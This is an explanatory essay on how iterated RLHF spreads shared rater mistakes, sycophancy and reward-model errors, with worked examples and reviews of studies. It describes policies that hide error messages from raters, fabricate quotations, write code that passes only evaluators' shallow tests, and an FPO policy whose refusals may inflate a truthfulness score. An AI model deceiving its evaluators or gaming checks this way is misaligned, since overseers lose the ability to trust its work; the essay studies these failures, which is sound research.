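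Random labeling errors do fairly little harm to reward models even without the correction. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and found that accuracy held up until the flip rate became high. The reward models became less confident, but accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. In simulations by Aouad and colleagues, noise slightly loosened the fit to their scaling law. Their theory suggests this is because, with noisy labels, the same trend appears only with more comparisons, once the noise averages out.

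Now suppose that 60% of raters prefer the polished wrong answer to the correct one. With 100 labels, the observed share will typically fall within about 5 percentage points of 60%, and with 10,000 within half a point, so adding labels only makes the estimate of the mistaken preference more precise. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that the reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities equal those behind the labels, and presents this as reassurance that good data and effective training yield an optimal reward model. But the proof also holds when the labels are biased. Correcting for random flips can even increase the error. If a developer assumes e = 0.2 when the 60% reflects a shared mistake, the formula raises the estimated preference for the wrong answer to 67%.

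A bias can matter even if it affects only a minority of raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress, perhaps towards replies that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no measurements of this, and their figures are illustrative. If 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and the state moves their preference by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. The fitted score difference is then only 0.12, but at β = 0.1 the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(1.2), or about 3.3.

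Whether raters' errors are correlated is a separate matter. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a set of instructions may err together, and this reduces the amount of independent information in their labels. For groups of n raters with correlation ρ within each group, the number of raters has to be divided by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ.

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the labels are as informative as labels from about 48 independent raters. The 3-point shift stays the same size but becomes much harder to detect. If each rater judges one pair, the standard error on a 50% preference rises from 1.6 points to 7.2.

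Reward models can also acquire biases that the raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traced several to features that were unevenly distributed in the training comparisons, and found that reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of human judges in 39.4% of its tests. Retraining can repair this kind of error, since raters labeling new comparisons would disagree with the reward model.

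### A worked example with three kinds of answer

The following model uses invented numbers to follow a shared mistake over several rounds. At the start, 50% of the policy's answers are correct, 40% are visibly wrong and 10% are plausibly wrong, which makes them polished errors. Raters prefer correct answers to visibly wrong ones by 9 to 1, but prefer plausibly wrong answers to correct ones by 3 to 2. In the previous section's model of raters, 70% of those who miss a mistake choose the polished answer, so a 3 to 2 preference means that one rater in seven notices the mistake.

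If a correct answer scores 0, a reward model that fits the raters perfectly gives a visibly wrong answer −log 9, or −2.20, and a plausibly wrong answer log 1.5, or 0.41. Each round starts from the previous policy and uses it as the reference for the KL penalty, with β = 1. Under the formula for the optimal policy, one round multiplies the share of visibly wrong answers by 1/9, the share of plausibly wrong answers by 1.5, and the share of correct answers by 1, then rescales all three to total 100%.

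In the first round the shares become 0.5, 0.044 and 0.15 before rescaling. They add up to 0.694, so the correct share is 0.5/0.694, or 72%.

| Policy | Correct | Visibly wrong | Plausibly wrong | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | −0.84 |
| After round 1 | 72.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | −0.05 |
| After round 2 | 68.5% | 0.7% | 30.8% | 0.11 |
| After round 3 | 59.7% | 0.1% | 40.3% | 0.16 |
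| After round 4 | 49.7% | under 0.1% | 50.3% | 0.20 |

The first round removes most of the visible errors, as RLHF should. There were so many of them that the share of correct answers rises even though polished errors more than double. After that, few visible errors are left to remove, so polished errors increase at the expense of correct answers. By the fourth round, the policy is right about as often as the starting model was, but almost all its remaining errors are ones that raters tend to prefer.

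The rise and fall resembles over-optimisation, but the reward model predicts the raters perfectly in every round, so retraining has no prediction errors to correct. The same raters would also miss the decline in a human evaluation. They would prefer the fourth policy to the first-round policy in about 55% of comparisons, although its share of correct outputs is 22 percentage points lower. They would prefer it to the starting model in 69% of comparisons, although it is no more often correct.

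### Changing the assumptions

If every round restarts from the starting model and penalises distance from it, the correct share stays at 72.0%. The raters' preferences haven't changed, so each new reward model gives the same scores and leads to the same ideal policy. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, restarts helped by removing the effects of an earlier, faulty reward model. Here they only stop the shared mistake from compounding, and polished errors remain at 21.6%.

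That protection depends on β. Four rounds with a moving reference and β = 1 lead to the same ideal policy as a single round against the starting model with β = 0.25. With β = 0.1, a single round leaves only 8% of answers correct, the same as ten rounds in the table would. A developer who restarts from the starting model every time but uses a small β can therefore end up with a worse policy than one who runs a few rounds with a larger β, each from the last policy.

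The outcome also depends on how raters treat polished errors. If they have no preference between correct answers and polished errors, the two stay at their starting ratio of 5 to 1. The correct share rises to 77.6% after one round and approaches 83.3%, and nearly all the remaining errors are polished ones, which are harder to find. If raters prefer the correct answers by 3 to 2, polished errors become rarer along with visible ones, and the correct share reaches 96% after four rounds. A small change in how many raters notice an error can therefore reverse the drift.

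The model greatly simplifies real training. Every answer of one kind gets the same score, and the Bradley–Terry formula fixes raters' preference for plausibly wrong answers over visibly wrong ones at 13.5 to 1. The reward model has unlimited data, and the policy reaches the ideal in every round, which real training does not. The raters never learn to spot polished errors, even when half the answers they see contain them. Real policies also write on thousands of subjects, and training on those where raters can recognise the truth might improve accuracy on the others.

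The reward model may also be unable to represent the feature that misleads the raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) studies reward models that score answers on an explicit list of criteria. Such a model has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information the criteria leave out, but it can still learn biases that the criteria describe. In the paper, Google's Gemma model judged answers by the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's preferences gave it a positive weight.

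### When optimisation amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this drift occurs in general. They study answers that agree with a user's false belief, but their central result covers any feature of an answer. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that have it, and m₀ the average over those that don't. Under the ideal policy, the share changes by

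p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all the answers. For the polished errors in the first round above, p is 0.1, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 0.605 and Z is 0.694. The formula gives an increase of 11.6 percentage points, which matches the table.

The feature therefore spreads exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p × (1 − p) also means that optimisation has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Repeated rounds weaken this safeguard. If polished errors start at 0.1% of answers and all the others are correct, a 3 to 2 preference for the errors, with β = 1 and a moving reference, brings them to half of all answers in about 17 rounds.

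When optimisation is light, the condition for the feature to spread is that answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the raters. Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, can create it. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in such pairs. If it doesn't, the raters' bias towards agreeing answers must exceed a bound on the resulting error to guarantee that those answers score higher on average.

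The average log-odds can favour one kind of answer even when raters choose the other more often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because the servile answers' log-odds are so strongly negative. Very light optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly less common. Stronger optimisation, at β = 1, would make it more common, since the servile answers would have almost vanished and the rest outscore the corrections. Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which agreement spreads at first but declines under strong enough optimisation because a few corrections have extremely high scores.

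They also measured how often the gap appears in practice. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest. As n grew, best-of-n sampling with the same reward model chose agreeing answers more often for those questions, but corrections more often for the rest.

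The experiment supports the predicted direction better than the exact percentage. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so a more encouraging style may explain some of the gap. The theory covers only a single pass with unlimited data. It does not model the loop in which new policies produce new comparisons, although the same formula applies to each pass if the bias is fixed.

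Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when people judge answers to their own prompts, as the raters did for both Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 2. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, and a rater who is also the user always shares it. None of these studies compared raters judging answers to their own prompts with raters judging answers to other people's.

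*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses repeated rounds of training for image generators. In each round, users pick one image from each set of K that the model produces, and the next model trains on the picks, without a reward model. If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and K is very large, each round still multiplies an image's probability by the exponential of its score, as in the worked example. The paper proves that average quality, as defined by users' choices, keeps rising while variation in that quality disappears. The process converges on the highest-scoring images that the first model could already produce. In the worked example, that limit is a policy whose answers are all plausibly wrong.

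In their experiments with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a bias emerged that nobody had put into the reward directly. The simulated user preferred pictures that a classifier could label confidently, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became increasingly uneven over repeated rounds.

Adding data from outside the loop limited the damage. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Consistent with this, Ferbach and colleagues prove that with this mixture and a choice between two pictures, the KL divergence from the original data can never exceed log 2, and no picture can become more than twice as common as it was. In the worked example, polished errors could therefore rise from 10% to at most 20%.

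### Errors outside the rater's view

Raters can also make mistakes because part of the work is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that installs software and can either show its error messages or hide them from the user. The rater sees only the log, so if the log is clean, the rater can't tell whether the system left the computer untouched or tried to install the software, failed and hid the error message.

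The paper assumes that raters choose between logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each log by its expected value given what they believe it means. Suppose an untouched computer is worth 0 and a failed installation −1, and the rater believes that 90% of clean logs come from untouched computers and the rest from failed installations. The rater then values a failure with a clean log at −0.1, but the same failure with visible error messages at −1. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns these mistaken values and favours the policy that hides its errors.

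Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the same events always produce the same log. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy that maximises apparent value but falls short of the best true value must lead raters to overestimate its work more, give up some real value to make good work look better (for instance by filling the log with reassuring detail), or do both. They call the first "deceptive inflation", but define it only by what raters believe and what happened, not by intent.

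The exception is when raters know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly about it. Apparent and true value then coincide on average, because the raters know how often this policy's clean logs conceal a failure. The researchers consider that unrealistic. It would be even harder in a retraining loop, because raters would have to revise their beliefs every time the policy changed. A weaker version is plausible, though. Raters who learn that the latest policy hides failures may start to distrust clean logs, and their new labels could then discourage the behaviour that their old labels encouraged.

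### Old comparisons keep old mistakes

Those old labels usually stay in the training set. Suppose the developers in the worked example discover the problem before the fourth round and give raters a reference source, and raters then choose the correct answer over the plausibly wrong one 90% of the time. If each round collects 1,000 random pairs, the first three batches contain about 100, 311 and 422 pairs that match a correct answer with a plausibly wrong one, and the fourth contains 481. Across all four batches, raters chose the plausibly wrong answer in about 42% of these pairs.

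A reward model trained only on the fourth batch would score correct answers 2.20 points higher than polished errors, while one trained on all the data scores them 0.33 points higher. The model trained on all the data now favors correct answers, but at β = 1 the next round would multiply the odds of a polished error by about 0.7, compared with 0.11 using the fourth batch alone. The more labels the developers collected that reflect the old preference, the longer it takes for new labels to reverse it.

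Keeping all the comparisons worked best in simulations by Wolf and colleagues, but the labels there were correct by definition, so old data could become less relevant but not wrong. With real raters, keeping old batches also keeps the raters' mistakes. Discarding those batches would remove the mistakes along with all the correct judgments, including the evidence about visible errors. The current policy makes too few visible errors for new batches to replace that evidence.

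Developers can't tell from ordinary accuracy checks which old labels to distrust. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production loop for chat models that adds new comparisons in every iteration. On the combined test data, its reward models' accuracy rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for one kind of comparison and from 57.3% to 65.0% for another. The paper takes these steady gains as a sign that labels from different periods are consistent. This is reasonable, and many of the preferences may be matters of taste in a product built around engaging conversation. But raters who made the same factual mistake every month would also produce consistent labels. In the worked example, the batches don't conflict until the fourth round, when the raters start getting the answer right.

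## How a policy's outputs shape the next reward model even with correct labels

A reward model learns from both the labels and which answers get labeled. In iterated RLHF, the policy produces those answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this dependence on the policy can make training go wrong even if every label is correct.

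### The policy moves first

They treat a round of retraining as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing outputs, and the reward model follows because developers refit it to labels on those outputs. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ*(θ) the parameters of a reward model fitted to that policy's outputs. The leader's payoff is then

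F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)),

where J is the usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. Since θ appears twice, a small change in the policy affects the payoff in two ways:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which shows how to raise the current reward model's scores. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering term. It combines how far retraining would move the reward model's parameters after a change in the policy with how that move would alter the policy's average score. PPO omits this term because it treats the reward model as fixed while the policy trains.

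To calculate the steering term, the researchers use influence functions, a tool from statistics. An influence function estimates how a fitted model's parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. For an answer with loss ℓ, it is

−H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ.

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the example moves the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and its inverse determines how far they move, which is less where the loss curves more steeply. The full gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with a modified reward. Each answer gets its current score, plus a bonus if training on it would raise the average score of the policy's outputs, or minus a deduction if it would lower that average.

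Other researchers choose different players or a different order of play. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the provider of the reward model moves first and the language model responds. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are policies, and the second sees the first one's answer. *PARL* (2023), an earlier framework for training robots, is also based on the fact that the policy generates the data that shapes its own objective, but it makes the reward model the leader. In the loop that Wolf and colleagues ran, each model responds to the other in turn, so the choice of leader mostly determines which model's ability to anticipate the other gets studied.

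### What the correction does to an overrated answer

Inverting H is impractical for a large reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore treat H as the identity matrix and count only an answer's effect on its own score. If the reward model trains on half the squared error between its score r and the true quality U, the steering term becomes

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖².

Here ‖∇r‖² is the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters. It measures how strongly the score responds to training. Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds this correction, multiplied by a weight γ, to the policy's objective.

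Suppose an answer has a score of 8, a true quality of 5 and a squared gradient length of 2. The correction is −3 × 2 = −6. With γ = 0.1, the corrected score is 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, so the answer now ranks below an accurately scored answer at 7.5. An underrated answer with a score of 5, a quality of 8 and the same squared gradient length would gain 0.6.

The correction is proportional to how much retraining would change the score. One training step on the overrated answer, with a learning rate of 0.01, would lower its score by about 0.06. FPO deducts a multiple of this drop while the policy is still training, so the policy is rewarded less for answers that the next reward model would score lower.

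Because developers don't know U, the researchers also propose a "lookahead" version that replaces the correction with the change in an answer's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If the score has just fallen from 8.2 to 8.0, the lookahead version treats the answer as probably still overrated. For comparisons, it uses changes in the difference between two answers' scores to estimate how much the reward model overestimates the chance that one answer will win.

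With human raters, both versions would correct towards the raters' judgement. Suppose raters mistakenly value the answer above at 9. The correction becomes −(8 − 9) × 2 = +2, and FPO would encourage a polished error that ordinary training had so far scored lower than the raters did.

The exact steering term has another drawback. Gauthier and colleagues note that it gives an answer a bonus if producing that answer pushes the reward model towards overestimating it. A policy optimised with perfect foresight could therefore gain by inflating its own future scores. They argue that the full solution is still better aligned than the outcome of ordinary training. The simplified correction largely avoids this incentive, because training on a correctly labelled answer moves that answer's score towards its true value.

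### How correct labels can lead to the wrong place

An invented example with one feature shows how training can fail even when every label is correct. Let L be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and let its true quality be 10 − 1.5 × (L − 2)², so that 200 words is best. The reward model scores the answer as w × L and can learn only the slope w. The policy maximises this score minus L²/8, which stands in for the KL penalty, so it writes answers of length L = 4w. After each answer, training adjusts w slightly to bring the score closer to the true quality.

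| Slope w | Length of the policy's answers | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 words | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 300 words | 8.5 | 2.25 |
| 1.00 | 400 words | 4.0 | 4.00 |

In the first row, the policy's answer is the best length, but the reward model scores it far too low. The slope is the only number in the reward model that can change, so training on the correct label makes it steeper, which favours longer answers. The process stops at 400 words, where the reward model's score is exactly right and further labels on those answers don't change it, but their quality is 4 instead of 10.

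FPO would counteract this. At w = 1, a 300-word answer scores 3 but deserves 8.5, and the squared gradient length is L², or 9. Multiplying the 5.5-point gap by 9 gives a correction of 49.5. At γ = 0.1, that is enough to make the 300-word answer clearly preferable to the 400-word one.

The simplest experiment by Gauthier and colleagues has the same structure with more dimensions. The policy outputs 50 numbers, only three of which are meant to carry useful information. A linear reward model is trained to predict a quality that peaks at one point. Under ordinary training, the policy increasingly used the other 47 numbers to raise its score, and true quality fell. The researchers also prove that an idealised version of this process settles beyond the best point on its path.

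In a second experiment, the output was a list of ten numbers and the reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. The reward model trained on the 50 most recent outputs, all labelled with their exact quality. Over 4,000 iterations, ordinary training approached the best output and then drifted away. FPO, which used the true quality in its correction, came close and stayed there. The pattern held across five random seeds.

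Further tests showed that ordinary training did much better with a less restricted reward model:

- Widening both layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse.
- Keeping the last 500 outputs instead of 50 did not consistently help.
- Keeping every output let ordinary training approach the best point, even with the small network.

The last finding agrees with Wolf and colleagues, who got their best results by keeping all comparisons. Large reward models and full histories are already common, so these experiments don't show that a well-resourced training loop would collapse without FPO.

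They also cast doubt on part of the paper's explanation. Its abstract describes outputs "whose feedback reinforces the very errors it exploits", but a correct label on an overrated answer lowers that answer's score, as in the 0.06-point drop above. An appendix gives a more plausible account, in which the reward model corrects the error, but by then the policy has moved on to other answers that the reward model has not yet learned to judge. Reinforcement can still happen indirectly when the reward model is too simple. In the length example, correct labels on good answers made longer, worse ones look better.

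This failure is a mismatch between the reward model's scores and the raters' judgments. Enough capacity and varied enough training data could fix it, but they would not fix the failure described in the previous section, where the labels themselves are biased.

### A test on Llama

Gauthier and colleagues then tried FPO on the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the training program selected one and fine-tuned the policy on it. Ordinary training selected the answer with the highest reward-model score, while FPO added its correction before selecting. The reward model then learned from comparing the selected answer with one written by a frozen copy of the original Llama.

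The same frozen copy acted as the oracle, whose preferences counted as true in the experiment. It gave each answer a utility of 5 minus the average loss per token, within fixed limits, so an answer scored well if its wording was predictable to the original model. A common misconception in familiar words could therefore score well. The labels were correct only in that they matched the experiment's own definition of quality.

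After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA without knowing which policy had written which answer.

| Comparison | First policy wins | Second policy wins | Ties | First policy's share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
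| FPO with oracle preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is large but hard to interpret. This version of FPO queries the oracle on all eight candidates to calculate its correction, whereas ordinary training uses the oracle only to label the candidate it has already selected. The advantage could therefore come from this extra information rather than from foresight. A test that selected answers by the oracle's preferences alone would help to separate the two explanations. Following the oracle also favours answers to which the original Llama assigns high probability, which may keep the policy from drifting, much as a KL penalty does. The comparisons include only the three trained policies, so they don't show whether ordinary training made Llama less truthful or FPO made it more truthful.

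The lookahead version is a fairer test because it selects answers without consulting the oracle, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win reduces its win rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was trained only once, so the p-value reflects variation among questions, not among runs.

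The approximation behind the lookahead version worked reasonably well. In 92.7% of cases, its estimate agreed with the oracle about whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident. The correction also changed which answer was selected in 224 of the 500 iterations, so a lack of changes can't explain the small gain.

The judge's instructions also matter because they penalized confident false statements and counted a long answer containing a hallucination as a loss. A refusal contains no false statement, and several of the published examples from the FPO policy are refusals. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, the ordinarily trained policy answered about 2%, which is false, while the FPO policy with oracle preferences said it couldn't provide that information. The same FPO policy also declined to name the United Arab Emirates from an easy description and wouldn't say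 whether vaccines modify DNA, although the ordinarily trained policy answered both correctly. The paper doesn't count the refusals, so it's unclear how much of the 63.2% they explain. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was about 49% for all three policies.

The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The training ran on a laptop, and the policy's answers during training were at most 32 tokens long, which leaves little room for the detailed, well-structured errors that are hardest for raters to catch.

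### The assumption about the reward model's loss

The derivation requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Such a loss has one lowest point, so each policy leads to exactly one retrained reward model, and that model changes smoothly as the policy changes. Neural networks' losses generally lack this property. In their small neural-network setting, Gauthier and colleagues checked the loss at 81 points during training and found that it curved downwards in at least one direction at all of them.

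They also compared the simplified correction with the version that inverts H, and found that the two pushed the policy in almost the same direction at 93% of those points. This supports the simplification, but it doesn't show that the original formula predicts the effect of retraining, because that formula relies on the assumption that failed.

The assumption was closer to holding in the Llama experiment, because the researchers trained only the reward model's final linear layer, for which the comparison loss is convex. But a reward model with one trainable layer has limited capacity, and in the earlier experiment collapse was worst when capacity was limited. The test therefore provides little evidence about reward models whose parameters are all trained.

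*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) suggests one way to relax the assumption. It describes how a model affects its future data in terms of its predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions even when it isn't in a network's parameters. Gauthier and colleagues leave extending their own theory to future work.

### When the loop settles, and when it doesn't

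The 2023 paper builds on a wider theory of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use would produce the same model. People often retrain in order to reach a stable model, but it isn't necessarily the best one.

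They show this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. If a forecast of 0.5 + θ makes the actual chance 0.7 + 0.1θ, the stable forecast, where forecast and chance agree, is 72.2%. But a forecast of 75%, which raises the actual chance to 72.5%, has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2000 instead of 0.2006). Its error is lower because it makes the coin easier to predict, even though it is less accurate about the probability.

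The 400-word answers in the length example are the same kind of stable point. The reward model scores them perfectly, so retraining on them changes nothing, even though a different reward model would have led the policy to better answers. A developer who checked accuracy only on the policy's latest outputs would see no problem.

The choice of answers to compare can change where the loop settles. Suppose raters now choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with true quality as the score, and the slope again changes slowly. If they always compare the policy's answer with a fixed 100-word answer, the loop settles at about 257 words. If they compare two slightly different answers from the current policy, it settles at about 185 words, which is the best length once the penalty is included. Comparing answers of 290 and 310 words shows that the shorter one is better, while comparing a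 300-word answer with the 100-word one shows only that the longer one is no worse.

This favours comparing fresh answers with each other, but that can cause trouble when preferences have no consistent order. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated rounds of IPO, one of the relatives of DPO mentioned earlier. They consider three answers where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.5 + m. Such a cycle can arise when raters weigh several qualities against each other. The balanced policy gives each answer a probability of one third, but any small departure from it leads to lasting oscillation if

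α² + (m × s × λ)² / 3 > 1.

Here λ is the share of compared answers that come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The update strength s is the reciprocal of the KL coefficient β from earlier sections. The parameter α runs from 0, when the reference model stays fixed, to 1, when each round uses the previous policy as its reference.

With m = 0.2, s = 4, α = 0.9 and all answers drawn from the current policy, the left side is 1.02 and the policy oscillates. Once A becomes common, most comparisons involve A, and C does well because it beats A. The next policies favour C, which gives B an advantage, and the cycle continues. Drawing half the answers from a fixed source lowers the left side to 0.86, and small departures then shrink to nothing.

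Chen and colleagues also simulated the loop, using human ratings of four answers to each prompt. On average, oscillations grew with α and with s × λ. But only 118 of the prompts contained a cycle, while 4,924 had a consistent order. Some of those cycles may be artificial, because the researchers compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness for one pair and correctness for the next.

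## A disputed experiment on whether training teaches models to fool raters

The evidence so far on how shared mistakes spread through training comes mostly from calculations and simulated raters. Testing this with people requires tasks with known answers, evaluators who haven't seen those answers, and outputs from before and after RLHF. Wen and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 and concluded that RLHF had made their policies better at convincing people but hardly more often correct. A later inspection of their code found training faults that make the result much harder to interpret.

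### Questions and programs with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy chose an option and wrote an argument for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answers.

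The second task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. For each problem, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Problems had 34 tests on average.

Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. For the questions, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier experiment on debate, so the policy was writing as an advocate before RLHF began. For the programs, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 sample solutions. They then used PPO to train three policies, each with a different reward:

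- For the questions, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their arguments. The people who gave those verdicts had no time limit.
- Also for the questions, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better answer.
- For the programs, a fixed rule gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

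Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the rule for programs on a shortcut they saw their evaluators take. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and rarely tried complicated inputs. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators' verdicts and true correctness.

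### How the researchers counted false positives

Thirty-five people hired through a freelance website judged the answers to the questions. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model.

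The evaluators could see the whole passage but had only three minutes for each answer. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained policy, and nobody judged the same question twice.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. The researchers calculated it only for questions that both models got wrong, which makes the comparison fairer because the trained policy might otherwise have failed on a harder set of questions. Each question had two options, so both models had chosen the same wrong one and only their arguments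 differed.

Each setting covered 250 questions. The researchers drew 200 of them, in balanced numbers, from questions that both models got right and questions that both got wrong, so each false positive rate is probably based on about 100 questions.

### More approval, little gain in correctness

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
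| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. The evaluators did not seem to try less hard on the trained policy's work. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

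The error rates show how little the evaluators could tell about the answers. Roughly half the answers to the questions were correct. In that case, the approval rate for correct answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones equals

1 − 2 × error rate.

With the general reward, this difference fell from about 18 points to 4. With the task-specific reward, it fell from 14 points to −17, so evaluators approved wrong answers more often than correct ones. Part of the reason may be that the wrong options had been chosen because they tempted people.

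The increases in evaluators' error rates are unlikely to be due to chance in the two question settings (p = 0.003 in both). The result for programs is less certain, with ten evaluators and p = 0.049. Because these tests treat the evaluators as the source of variation, they can't show whether a second training run with the same settings would have produced an equally convincing policy.

Wen and colleagues also report that evaluators approved wrong outputs with more confidence after RLHF, but they advise caution about this result. One reason may be that the payments rewarded overconfidence. At full confidence, a verdict on a program paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. At 75% confidence, it paid $4 or $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, but only $2 by answering "unsure".

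### What made the wrong outputs convincing

One question was about what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do. The starting model and the trained policy both wrongly answered that it would bring publishers more money. The starting model gave a vague argument about publishers saving on costs. The trained policy presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The researchers classify this evidence as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason, although a gain to the whole economy doesn't show that publishers would earn more.

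The starting model also invented evidence, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. The model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent, and some included real fragments of the passage quoted out of context, which an evaluator would find in a quick search of the text.

The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator rejected it because it was divided into clear parts and the faulty part was easy to find.

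The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that do one job) and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code tested it instead. The policy also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. These cases show how evaluators went wrong, but not how often each kind of mistake occurred.

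A policy can do all of this without intending to mislead. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended by the developers". They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the policy trained with the two-test rule.

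### Rewarding true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward for being right, to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more persuasive regardless of the type of reward. Only answers that chose the correct option and programs that passed all the tests earned the reward. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness improved, and approval rose slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than with the original rewards. For programs, the evaluators' confidence also became a better predictor of correctness. This supports the claim that the imperfect rewards caused most of the problem.

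The control is harder to interpret for the questions because it made the reward accurate but also independent of the argument. A policy rewarded only for its choice of option is not trained to argue well, and evaluators often answered "unsure", which counts as not approving. A more informative control would have rewarded convincing arguments while checking them against the passage.

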